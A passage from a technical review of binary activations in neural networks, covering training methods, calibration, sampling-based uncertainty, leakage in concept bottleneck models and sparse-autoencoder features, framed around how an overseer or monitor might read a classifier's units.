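where y is the pre-activation and k a slope that the network learns. The output is graded only for pre-activations between −1/(2k) and 1/(2k). Training adds −log k to the loss, which falls as k grows. At k = 1, the Equifax question's pre-activation of 0.2 gives 0.7 and the malware order's 6 gives 1. At k = 10, both give 1. With a weak penalty, 70–90% of the values became binary and the network kept its original accuracy. The researchers then strengthened the penalty to convert the rest, and replaced the units with real steps once training was over.

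They also tried an entropy penalty, which treats a unit's output p as a probability and adds

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

to the loss. H is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. For a sigmoid unit, gradient descent on H changes the pre-activation in proportion to z·p(1 − p). This moves every positive sum up and every negative sum down, whether or not the request is dangerous. The ordinary loss resists only where the network's answers get worse. Wu and colleagues found that the penalty generally worked, but that choosing its strength for each layer was tricky.

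A third approach sharpens the activation function gradually during training, for example by raising the gain g in σ(gz). Leblanc and Germain (2022), in *Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks*, call this continuous binarization. Training starts with a low gain because a steep sigmoid has almost no gradient except near z = 0. At z = 1, the slope is about 0.2 for a gain of 1 and 0.0005 for a gain of 10. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) describes the limit, called a saturated network, in which all the weights grow without bound and simple neurons output only 0 or 1.

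The *straight-through estimator* uses a real step from the start. The network computes its answer with the step's output b. When the computer works backwards from the loss L to the weights, it replaces the step's true slope of 0 with 1:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

If a higher output b would lower the loss, the straight-through estimator's update raises the unit's input z by the same amount whether z is −0.1 or −6. Leblanc and Germain note that the estimator is convenient but lacks solid theoretical grounds. *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016) describes networks whose weights and activations are both binary. Training keeps a full-precision copy of each weight so that small updates can add up until the binary weight flips.

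The training method affects what a monitor can learn from a unit's weighted sum. The straight-through estimator does not directly train the sum's distance from the threshold to be meaningful. When training adds noise, a larger distance makes the unit less likely to flip, so the distance reflects how well the unit resists that noise. This may or may not correspond to the probability of danger.

### Recurrent networks trained with noise

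Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained networks with 20 hidden units on nine regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. One of these languages contains every string with an even number of a's. They also trained networks to add numbers in base 2 and base 4. The networks reached 100% accuracy on training and validation data in every task.

The noise made the active units almost perfectly binary. Without noise, a typical unit's outputs covered the whole range from −1 to 1, but with noise they lay only at the two ends. Units a task didn't need stayed near 0. For Tomita 3, a language with no odd run of b's after an odd run of a's, only four of the 20 units were active, and their patterns formed eight tight clusters. A given symbol moved every point in one cluster to the same next cluster, so the researchers could write the network as a table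 of states and transitions. Merging the equivalent states left five, the smallest number that can recognise the language. In the network for base-4 addition, only one unit fed back into the hidden layer, so it presumably stored the carry.

These networks were also very stable. They were trained on strings of at most 100 characters but stayed 100% accurate on strings of a million. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network with graded memory, started to fail at around 300,000 characters on Tomita 3, and much earlier on a language that requires remembering the first letter. When the researchers pushed the units away from their usual values, the activity returned to the cluster centres within a few steps. The same researchers' *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) also reports that noise made the models simpler, easier to interpret and, on several problems,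 more accurate.

However, the tasks involve no uncertainty that on/off units could erase. Every string either belongs to the language or doesn't, and the network receives each symbol without error, so the true probability of membership is always 0 or 1.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández did not test noisy strings, and the result could be very different if the network sometimes misread a symbol. Suppose each symbol has a 1% chance of being swapped, a for b or b for a. A network that tracks whether the number of a's is even would then be right with probability (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2 after n symbols, which is 99% after one symbol and 57% after 100. A unit that stores only "even" or "odd" would have the same value whether that probability was 99% or 57%. The networks' stability might even do harm, because a value halfway between "even" and "odd" could drift to one end within a few steps.

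### Binary-activated networks as readable predictors

Leblanc and Germain use on/off units to predict numbers from tables of data. Their algorithm builds a network one unit at a time. Each first-layer unit splits the cases with a threshold on a weighted sum of at most two features, placed so that cases on the same side have similar labels. The output layer adds or subtracts a fixed amount depending on the side, and the algorithm fits the next unit to the remaining errors.

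For a dataset of house prices, a network with five such units was at least as accurate as a regression tree with three levels of yes/no questions. Its whole calculation fits in one formula, in units of $100,000:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{price} = 1.00 &+ 1.27\,[\text{income} > 65.46] + 1.01\,[0.59\,\text{age} + \text{income} > 63.56] \\ &+ 0.60\,[\text{income} > 28.20] + 0.36\,[\text{bedrooms} > 622] + 0.27\,[\text{age} > 20]\end{aligned}$$

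Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Income is the median household income in a block of houses, in thousands of dollars. Age is the median age of the houses, and bedrooms is the total number of bedrooms in the block.

An overseer can check this formula by hand and see what its thresholds discard. For blocks with a median age of 10 years and the same number of bedrooms, the formula gives the same price at an income of $29,000 as at $57,000. But the price jumps by $60,000 when income rises from $28,100 to $28,300. Altman and Royston's warning about patients just on either side of a cut-off applies here too.

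Leblanc and Germain compared their algorithm on seven datasets with five other ways of training binary networks. Theirs had the lowest error on three datasets, including house prices, where its mean squared error was 0.32 and the next best was 1.65. On hourly bike rentals, its error was about twice that of the best method. It usually needed far fewer units than the other methods. Since all the methods produce binary networks, the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy networks lose by using on/off units.

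Leblanc and Germain also prove a lower bound on the error. Each pattern of 0s and 1s in the first hidden layer corresponds to a region of the input space. The network gives one prediction for the whole region, and later layers can merge regions but never split them. If n_r of the n training cases fall in region r, the mean squared error on the training data is at least

$$\sum_r \frac{n_r}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(y \text{ in region } r)$$

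which is the average spread of the true values y within the regions. More units can divide the space more finely and lower this bound. The price formula doesn't output the spread, but anyone with the training data could calculate it for each region and attach it to the prediction as an estimate of uncertainty.

### Why the final output can still be graded

In a classifier with on/off hidden units, the last layer often has full-precision weights and a sigmoid or a softmax, the version of the sigmoid for several classes. The last layer can express doubt when the hidden units disagree. Suppose three hidden units each switch on for 80% of dangerous requests and 20% of harmless ones, make their errors independently, and see equally many requests of each kind. A unit that is on raises the log-odds of danger, ln(p/(1 − p)), by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and a unit that is off lowers them by the same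 amount. The last layer adds these contributions and applies the sigmoid:

| Units on | Log-odds of danger | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.16 | 0.985 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1.39 | 0.20 |
| 0 | −4.16 | 0.015 |

These outputs are perfectly calibrated. If the three units were copies of one another, the correct output with all of them on would be 0.80, but the same weights would still give 0.985. Training on labelled data can correct the weights for overlap between the units, though the overlap may differ for new kinds of request.

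Experiments confirm that a graded output layer can work well when its inputs are 0s and 1s. Wu and colleagues trained a network in which only the last hidden layer was binary. Its accuracy was 75.8% on CIFAR-10, against 75.4% for the ordinary network, and 56.1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, against 56.7%. These figures measure only how often the top answer is right.

In *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Spiking Neural Networks via MC-dropout*, Sun, Yin and Bohté (2023) also provide some evidence about the probabilities. A spiking network runs for several time steps. Each unit accumulates its input in an internal value called the membrane potential, and outputs a 1 (a spike) when this passes a threshold and a 0 otherwise. The standard design they started from takes its answer from the number of spikes in a group of output units. They instead computed the class probabilities from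 the output units' graded membrane potentials, and report better uncertainty estimates at similar accuracy.

### Accuracy and calibration with binary activations

Most studies of binary networks measure only accuracy. The survey *Binary Neural Networks* (2020) concludes that binarizing activations reduces accuracy more than binarizing weights does. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, *BiPer* (2024) reports 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with binary weights and graded activations, against 91.7% at full precision. With both weights and activations binary, *OvSW* (2024) reports 87.7%, against 92.1% at full precision. The larger ResNet-18 lost less, with 93.2% against 94.8%, perhaps because it has more units to share the information. When Wu and colleagues enlarged their fully binarized CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy also improved, from 72.1% to 75.7%.

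A drop in accuracy doesn't show whether calibration changed. A network could make more errors and lower its confidence to match, or make the same number of errors with worse-calibrated probabilities.

Sun and colleagues did measure calibration on CIFAR-10. Their table includes *log loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Lower is better. Some of the networks use dropout, which switches off a random set of units at each step or run. All of them ran for four time steps:

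| Spiking network | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, answer from the last step | 88.9% | 0.43 | 0.058 |
| One network with dropout, answers averaged over the steps | 90.2% | 0.38 | 0.040 |
| One network with dropout, five runs averaged | 90.5% | 0.32 | 0.026 |
| Five separately trained networks, averaged | 90.9% | 0.29 | 0.012 |

An ECE of 0.012 shows that a system with on/off hidden units can have well-calibrated outputs. We can't tell from the table how much the on/off units worsen calibration, because it includes no graded network of the same design. Guo and colleagues found that single graded networks can be overconfident too, so the spikes may contribute little to the 0.058 in the first row. A spiking unit is also somewhat more graded than a single step function, since it can fire anywhere from zero to four times in four steps.

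None of these studies compares the ECE, log loss or selective prediction of a fully binary network with those of a full-precision network that has the same design and training. Such a comparison would take fairly little extra work, because researchers already train both kinds of network to compare their accuracy. Without it, there is no good estimate of how binary activations alone change output calibration.

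### Recovering uncertainty by sampling

Averaging improved calibration in Sun and colleagues' experiment, and it can also recover graded information from a single on/off unit if something random varies between runs. In Peters and Welling (2018), *Probabilistic Binary Neural Networks*, training learns a probability for each binary weight instead of a fixed value. The pre-activation of a unit then varies from one sampled network to the next, roughly as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the unit switches on with probability

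$$P(\text{on}) = \Phi(\mu/s)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable.

With s = 1, a unit whose mean pre-activation is 0.2 is on in 58% of the sampled networks, and a unit at 6 is on in practically all of them, so repeated samples work like a group of units with independent noise. With s = 0.05, the unit at 0.2 is on in 99.997% of the samples, so the two units are again almost indistinguishable. Sampling therefore helps only if the randomness is large enough compared with the distance from the threshold. Repeated runs of a network with fixed weights and thresholds add no information because they all give the same 0s and 1s.

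Samples can also help to separate two kinds of doubt. Suppose two sampled networks both give a request a 0.5 probability of danger, while for another request one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average is 0.5 both times, but only the second request makes the networks disagree. Katti, Ruah and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes2IMC*, measure this with entropy:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\overline{H(p)}}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}}_{\text{model uncertainty}}$$

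where p is one sampled network's probability and the bars denote averages over networks. The total is 1 bit for both requests. For the first, all of it is data uncertainty, which comes from cases that are ambiguous in themselves. For the second, 0.47 bits are data uncertainty and 0.53 bits are model uncertainty, which comes from having too little training data of that kind. An overseer might send the second request to someone who can label it and add it to the training set.

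Peters and Welling note that their method can sample any number of networks without retraining. An overseer could therefore draw more samples for a request that looks doubtful.

In *Stochastic Spiking Neuron Based SNN Can be Inherently Bayesian* (Zheng, Liu and Yang, 2026), each unit draws its threshold from a learned distribution at every time step. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one run of eight steps had a log loss of 0.044, and averaging 16 runs reduced it to 0.033, with 99.1% accuracy. For the same total of 320 steps, 40 runs of eight steps gave a lower log loss (0.032) than 20 runs of 16 steps (0.042). Zheng and colleagues report better accuracy and log loss than existing Bayesian networks, which also treat some of their parameters as random. Those networks differ from theirs in more than the activations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on/off units.

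A confidence computed from repeated runs can depend on the number of runs. *Multi-Sample Online Learning for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) counts each run as a vote for one of three digits and applies a softmax to the vote counts. The winner has 60% of the votes whether five votes split 3–1–1 or fifty split 30–10–10, but its confidence is 0.79 in the first case and within a hundred-millionth of 1 in the second. An overseer would need to recalibrate this confidence whenever the number of runs changed.

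Ahmed, Danouchi and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-SpinDrop*, tested whether dropout can reveal unfamiliar inputs in networks with binary weights and activations. Their rule flags an image if a cautious estimate of the network's highest confidence, based on several runs, is below 0.9. It caught between 64% and 100% of the images in six unfamiliar sets, such as random noise and photographs of house numbers. The paper doesn't report how many familiar images the rule also flags. A network that was rarely confident about anything would also have a high detection rate. ECE or log loss could help rule this out, but the paper reports neither.

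Many studies of "Bayesian binary networks" make only the weights binary, so their calibration results don't apply to on/off activations. For example, Katti and colleagues report that the expected calibration error (ECE) of their hardware design stays stable for 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, but its hidden units are rectified linear units, which stay graded above zero. *On the Effects of Quantisation on Model Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Ferianc, Maji and colleagues, 2021) mainly covers networks with several bits per value, but it also describes earlier work by Su and colleagues (2019) in which both weights and activations had only two values. Su and colleagues found that such networks could preserve their uncertainty estimates, although their method did not work with batch normalisation or skip connections, which are standard in modern image networks.

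## Concept layers with hard and soft values

In a *concept bottleneck model*, people choose in advance what property each unit in one layer stands for, which nobody does for the hidden units of an ordinary network. The model first predicts these properties, called concepts, and then predicts its answer from them alone. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include a pointed beak and black wings, and the answer is the species. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) calls the two parts of the model the concept encoder, which turns the photograph into a score for each concept, and the label predictor, which turns the scores into an answer.

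Each score is usually the sigmoid of a weighted sum, so a concept layer is a row of named detectors. A *soft* layer passes the sigmoid outputs on as probabilities. A *hard* layer first converts each output to 0 or 1, usually with a threshold at 0.5.

The label predictor can learn either from the true concepts in the training data or from the encoder's predictions. In joint training, the encoder and label predictor learn at the same time, and the encoder can shift the concept scores to help the label predictor even if this makes them worse estimates of the concepts. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) therefore calibrate the scores of separately trained encoders but don't treat scores from joint training as true confidence.

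Concept layers appeal to overseers mainly because a person can correct a concept. If the model gives "black wings" a score of 0.9 and the wings are brown, the person sets the score to 0 and the label predictor computes a new answer. Setting a concept fully on or off is harder in soft layers that pass on the weighted sum instead of the probability, because the sigmoid reaches exactly 0 or 1 only at infinite sums. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) explain in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that researchers instead use the 5th and 95th percentiles of the concept's usual values. Either way, a full correction binarizes the concept for that case by replacing its graded score with one of two values.

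### When doubt about a concept is the clue

In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct small test of what a hard layer loses. They invented the datasets, so they knew what the concept could reveal. In most of the datasets, each case is a point in a plane, drawn from one of a few clusters, with one yes/no concept and one yes/no answer. A network with 128 hidden units predicts the concept. A nearest-neighbour classifier then predicts the answer from the three training points with the most similar concept values.

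In the OverlappingBlobs dataset, two clusters overlap. The concept is present in one and absent in the other, so a point's position doesn't show whether it has the concept. Both clusters have the answer 0. Uncertainty about the concept therefore indicates the answer, while knowing the concept's true value doesn't help.

Lockhart and colleagues compared hard and soft values, and also tried averaging each kind over repeated runs with dropout, which switches off a random set of hidden units each time. The table gives the share of correct answers, where guessing would score about 0.5:

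| Dataset | What the concept should reveal | Hard | Hard, averaged | Soft | Soft, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverlappingBlobs | The answer, through doubt | 0.519 | 0.952 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| AmbiguousBlobs | Something, through doubt | 0.486 | 0.595 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| Blobs | Nothing | 0.495 | 0.497 | 0.856 | 0.837 |
| NoConceptBlobs | Nothing (concept always absent) | 0.474 | 0.487 | 0.981 | 0.979 |
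| Odd or even digits, without 3s and 4s | Nothing | 0.505 | 0.502 | 0.673 | 0.649 |
| Odd or even digits, all | The answer for 3s and 4s | 0.596 | 0.598 | 0.642 | 0.627 |

Hard values did little better than guessing on OverlappingBlobs, while soft values were almost perfect. But soft values also did well on Blobs, where they should have been useless. The two Blobs clusters without the concept lie at different distances from the boundary between "absent" and "present", so a sigmoid might give about 0.12 for the nearer cluster and 0.02 for the farther one. The concept is clearly absent in both, but the clusters have different labels, and the label predictor can use the gap to tell them apart. This is *leakage*, which means the predicted value carries information that the concept's true value doesn't contain.

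Leakage also appears with real images. In the digit tasks, the only concepts are "is a 3" and "is a 4", and the model must predict whether the digit is odd or even. With all ten digits, these concepts determine the answer in about a fifth of cases, so guessing the rest should give an accuracy of about 0.6. Accuracy was 0.596 with hard values and 0.642 with soft values.

Averaging hard values over several dropout runs restores graded uncertainty without most of the leakage. Dropout shifts the concept's weighted sum a little in each run, so the averages are graded for cases near the threshold, as in Peters and Welling's sampled networks. Clear cases, which held the leaked information in Blobs, get the same value in every run. Averaging soft values doesn't remove the leakage, because a score of 0.12 stays close to 0.12 in every run.

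The repair was less reliable than the average of 0.952 suggests, since individual repeats of the experiment ranged from 0.698 to 1. On AmbiguousBlobs, where two clusters overlap only slightly, it reached 0.595. Some of the gap to the soft score of 0.995 is probably leakage, which the repair is meant to remove. The dataset may also be faulty. Lockhart and colleagues state that the two neighbouring clusters share an answer, so doubt between them indicates that answer, but the cluster centres they list belong to different answers. If the list is right, doubt alone reveals very little about the answer.

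All these figures are accuracies on tiny problems, and the experiment didn't measure calibration. But it shows that applying a threshold to a single concept can erase uncertainty needed to get the final answer right.

Using doubt this way can mislead users. Suppose one species nearly always sits in reeds that hide its tail. A soft layer would give "forked tail" about 0.5 for these photographs, and the label predictor could learn that 0.5 indicates this species. The score would be a reasonable estimate for the tail, but the prediction would depend on the reeds, and a user who read the list of concepts would think the tail mattered.

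### Measures of leakage count honest doubt as leakage

Researchers define leakage with mutual information. Let C be a concept's true value, Ĉ its predicted value, Y the true answer and X the image. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms:

$$\text{task leakage: } I(\hat{C}_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y) \qquad\qquad \text{inter-concept leakage: } I(\hat{C}_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$$

Task leakage occurs when the prediction for concept i contains more information about the answer than the concept itself does, and inter-concept leakage occurs when it contains more information about another concept j than concept i does. Ragkousis and Parbhoo measure leakage as I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information that the prediction adds about the answer once we know the true concept. Almudévar and colleagues set the stricter condition that I(Ĉ; X | C) be zero, so that the prediction contains no information about the image beyond the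 concept.

OverlappingBlobs is a good test of whether these definitions can separate legitimate doubt from leaked information. Suppose there are four equally large clusters and the encoder outputs the correct probabilities, which are 0.5 for the two overlapping clusters and 0 or 1 for the two clear ones. The prediction then determines the answer completely, although the true concept carries no information about it. In Blobs, suppose the encoder outputs 0.02, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.98 for the four clusters, although the concept is certain in all of them. The prediction again determines the answer.

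| Measure, in bits | OverlappingBlobs, honest doubt | Blobs, smuggled position |
|---|---|---|
| I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y) | 1 | 1 |
| I(Y; Ĉ \| C) | 1 | 1 |
| I(Ĉ; X \| C) | 1 | 1 |
| I(Y; Ĉ \| π) | 0 | 1 |

The three published measures give both cases the same score, so they can't be used to distinguish real uncertainty from leaked information. They all compare the prediction with the concept's true value, which often can't be determined from the encoder's input. The measure in the last row compares it with π, the true probability of the concept given the image. In OverlappingBlobs, π is 0.5 for the uncertain points, so the prediction adds no information beyond π. In Blobs, π is 0 or 1, and the difference between 0.02 and 0.12 is all leakage.

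Nobody knows π for real photographs, but recalibration can approximate it. Mapping scores to observed frequencies would turn both 0.02 and 0.12 into 0, which removes the leak, and would leave a 0.5 that reflects real uncertainty unchanged. This requires a method that can merge scores, such as binning or isotonic regression. Platt scaling, which Ragkousis and Parbhoo use for their yes/no concepts, keeps different scores different, so the label predictor can still use the difference. The distinction between leakage and real uncertainty is also less clear at high precision. If the clusters' tails overlap slightly, even the true probabilities differ in distant decimals, and a label predictor might use those differences.

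To estimate leakage, Almudévar and colleagues leave some known properties off the list of concepts and check whether the concept layer reveals them anyway. They train one classifier to predict a missing property from the true concepts alone, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the layer's values. On bird photographs, the values of an ordinary soft layer removed 3.8% of the uncertainty about the missing properties. The figure was similar for a hard model, at 3.9%, because the researchers measured its values before the threshold. A monitor that reads a hard layer's weighted sums therefore gets the leaked information along with the model's uncertainty about the concepts.

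Hard layers can also leak information after thresholding. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that adding meaningless hard concepts can improve a model's accuracy. Each extra concept divides the space of images in a different place, so together the concepts can narrow down where an image lies, much as staggered thresholds can narrow down a graded value.

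### Hard and soft layers on bird photographs

Research on concept layers relies heavily on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 312 yes/no attributes. Soft layers identify the species more accurately than hard ones when the list of concepts is incomplete:

| Comparison | Label predictor | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 45 of 112 concepts | Decision tree | 46.5% | 55.6% |
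| Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 45 of 112 concepts | Network that learns logical rules | 56.1% | 65.2% |
| Almudévar and colleagues, 12 of 27 groups of concepts | Small network | 75.5% | 77.6% |

The two models in each row predict the concepts about equally well, so the soft layers' advantage comes from how they pass the predictions on. Training may also explain part of it, because in Ragkousis and Parbhoo's comparison the soft label predictor learned from predicted concepts and the hard one from true concepts.

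Much of the advantage is probably leakage. In Almudévar and colleagues' experiment, the soft model was as accurate as a network with no concept layer (77.4%), despite having fewer than half of the groups of concepts. The contrast was greater on MPI3D, a set of images of simple objects, where the task is to identify an object's shape and the listed concepts are little help in identifying it. The soft model still got 99.9% right, while the hard one got 24.2%. The researchers also trained soft models with a penalty on any part of a concept's value that the true concept doesn't predict. The strictest penalty lowered accuracy to 24.9% on MPI3D and 73.5% on CUB.

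Ragkousis and Parbhoo try to confine leakage to cases where the available concepts are insufficient. They first fit a decision tree to the true concepts. Some of its branches end with several species that these concepts cannot separate, and they allow further splits on calibrated probabilities only there. One such branch ends with the red-bellied and the red-headed woodpecker, which the extended tree separates by whether the model gives "solid breast pattern" a probability of at least 70%. A user can see this rule and judge whether it makes sense. But the method recovered only a little of the lost accuracy, raising overall accuracy from 46.5% to 47.4%.

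CUB is a poor test of legitimate doubt because its labels don't record that doubt. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, point out that non-experts labelled the photographs, and that researchers then use a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same labels. A photograph can therefore have a label for the bird's belly even if the belly isn't visible. Training on these labels rewards a model for being certain about a part it can't see. The model can predict the label by recognising the species from other parts.

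### What a correction overwrites

Since a full correction binarizes a concept, it also deletes anything that leaked into the concept's graded score. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects accuracy, using generated pictures of two types of fictional robot that differ in features such as foot shape. When the concepts were the ones that define the types, correcting all of a model's uncertain concepts raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. When a program had labelled the concepts, correcting them to match those labels lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%.

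The researchers then "corrected" each model with its own answers, so that a score of 0.7 became 1 and a score of 0.2 became 0. No concept changed from present to absent or the reverse, yet on the automatically produced concepts accuracy fell by about as much as it had with the real corrections. The label predictors had relied on the exact scores. Wu and colleagues saw something similar when they added step functions to an already trained image classifier. An engineer therefore can't safely make a trained soft layer hard without retraining what follows it.

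Espinosa Zarlenga argues for controlling leakage instead of eliminating it. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will often be too inaccurate to be useful. Leakage is *benign*, on this view, if it meets two conditions. Split the layer's values into a part C̄ that corrections change and a residual part R that they leave alone. The conditions are then

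$$\text{sufficiency: } I(Y;R\mid C) \approx I(Y;X\mid C) \qquad\quad \text{localisation: } I(Y;\bar{C}_i \mid R_i,\hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

where the subscript −i means all concepts except concept i. Sufficiency means that the residual holds everything in the image that matters for the answer and that the concepts miss. Localisation means that what concept i contributes to the answer sits in the part that a correction changes. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the model's errors when all its concepts have their true values.

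The main experiment used only 22 of CUB's concepts. One model had a strict bottleneck, with a label predictor trained on true concepts. The other had 500 additional values with no assigned meaning, and its training included the extra loss term. The strict model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly and the other 73.3%, though they predicted concepts about equally well. The second model also benefited more from corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two label predictors, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two strict models trained from different random starts shared 4.5 on average. Without the extra loss term, a model with 500 additional values shared only 2.0 with the strict one.

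This is good evidence that a model can use extra information and still respond sensibly to corrections. It has less to do with hard and soft values, because both models had soft concepts and the additional values supplied the missing information. An overseer who reads only the 22 concepts would miss any doubt the model represents among the other 500.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, replied four months later in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They prove that correcting a concept can do unlimited harm even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as we like. Their proof uses a concept C and a hidden factor U, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an answer Y = C + bU. Here we use b = 3. The encoder's prediction Ĉ is wrong with a small probability p. The residual R is 0 if Ĉ and U are equal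 and 1 if they differ, so the label predictor can work out U by comparing Ĉ with R.

Suppose C = 1 and U = 0, so the right answer is 1, but the encoder predicts Ĉ = 0. The residual R is then 0. Because Ĉ and R are equal, the label predictor correctly decodes U as 0 and outputs 0, which is off by 1. Now a person corrects Ĉ to 1. The residual is still 0, so the two values differ, and the label predictor decodes U as 1 and outputs 4, which is off by 3. The label predictor needed the original, wrong prediction to decode the residual, and the correction removed it. At p = 0.01, correcting every error raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 0.09, and a larger b increases the harm. The shortfall in sufficiency is only 0.08 bits and shrinks towards zero as p does.

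The label predictor receives only 0s and 1s in this example, so hard concepts would not have prevented the harm. The theorem also contradicts Espinosa Zarlenga's paper less than it may seem to, because the paper already acknowledges that the two conditions don't guarantee useful corrections. The effect of a correction also depends on how the label predictor uses the values.

Most users would correct only some of the concepts, which can make the model's predictions worse. Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from CUB and trained three models on each. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the log loss by 0.0198 on average. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss still rose above the uncorrected model's at some point.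 A second loss term, which penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse, reduced this share to 51.4%.

These percentages overstate the harm, because the researchers counted increases as small as a hundred-millionth. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term alone, the increase at the worst point along the way averaged 0.0054, equivalent to lowering the probability of the right species by about half a percent of its value. Adding the second term cut this to 0.0004. These are averages over all the test photographs, so the harm for a single photograph could be much larger. The harm was also greater for sets of concepts that left more about the species unexplained.

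### Corrections from people who are unsure

The people who correct concepts are often unsure themselves. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who gave yes-or-no answers and was right 80% of the time. With the concepts that define the robots' types, the model's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 88.6% when the expert corrected at most one uncertain concept per robot, but only to 86.0% when the expert corrected all of them. The additional answers lowered accuracy, probably because they replaced the model's scores as if the expert were always right.

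An expert's answer is more useful if the model treats it as evidence rather than as a hard correction. Suppose an expert who is 80% reliable says a concept is present, and the expert's errors are independent of the model's. The answer multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the model's own calibrated score was 0.3, the combined probability is 0.63, but if the score was 0.02, the combined probability is only 0.08. A hard correction would set the concept's value to 1 in both cases.

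*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) examines how well existing models work when people express doubt. To test this, the researchers made a version of MNIST's handwritten digits with simulated uncertainty, and CUB-S, in which people relabelled the bird photographs and stated how sure they were. Existing models had weaknesses in handling uncertain corrections. Training on uncertain labels may reduce them, but the researchers regard the problem as open.

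A label predictor trained only on 0s and 1s will probably handle a value like 0.7 poorly, because its training included no such values. When Ragkousis and Parbhoo trained their rule-learning network on true concepts, it identified 56.1% of the birds from hard predictions but only 53.7% from probabilities. A 0.7 supplied by a person might cause the same problem. One workaround is to run the label predictor twice, with the concept set to 1 and then to 0, and average the two answers with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The final answer then reflects the uncertainty, even in a model with hard concepts. This wouldn't help in a case like OverlappingBlobs, where the label predictor's answer is a guess for both values and only the uncertainty is informative.

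Graded scores also help people decide which concepts to check. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models to classify completed Sudoku grids as valid or invalid, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. A model had to be 99% accurate on the grids it classified alone and could refer the rest. On blurry images, the standard concept bottleneck model classified 58.8% of the grids alone. For each referred grid, a simulated person checked up to three uncertain concepts, chosen by how much they could change the answer. This raised the share of grids classified to 70.6%, or 66.6% after subtracting a penalty for the checks. A concept layer that output only 0s and 1s would not have shown which rows, columns and blocks were uncertain.

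## Binarized features inside language models

An ordinary language model has no list of concepts chosen in advance, and its single neurons make poor detectors because most respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely explanation is that the model represents more properties than it has neurons, so it represents each property with a combination of neurons. Researchers therefore search trained models for combinations that each have one clear meaning, which they call features.

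### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The usual search tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network that learns to rewrite a model's internal values as a long list of features and then to rebuild the values from that list. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the two steps as

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

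where **x** holds the model's n internal values at one token, **f** holds the strengths of m features, with m much larger than n, and **x̂** is the reconstruction. Here σ stands for any activation function, most often the rectified linear unit. Training reduces the difference between **x** and **x̂** while keeping most features at zero. A common way to do this is the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero.

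A *transcoder* has the same structure, but it receives the input of one component of the model, such as a layer of neurons, and learns to predict that component's output. A skip-transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output.

In all these tools, each feature has a fixed direction, one column of W_dec, and the decoder adds up these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Inside the tool, strength therefore measures how far the model's internal values extend in that direction. Researchers have to check feature by feature whether greater strength also means the concept is more probable.

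### What a feature's strength means

Bricken and colleagues made such a check for a feature that responds to Arabic script. They could do so because the script has its own set of computer characters, which gives a nearly objective test of whether a token belongs to it. The last column below follows from their percentages and shows how much each reading multiplies the odds that a token is Arabic:

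| Reading of the feature | Tokens that are Arabic script | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| None (all tokens) | 0.13% | 1 |
| Barely active | 25% | about 260 |
| Active at any strength | 81% | about 3,300 |
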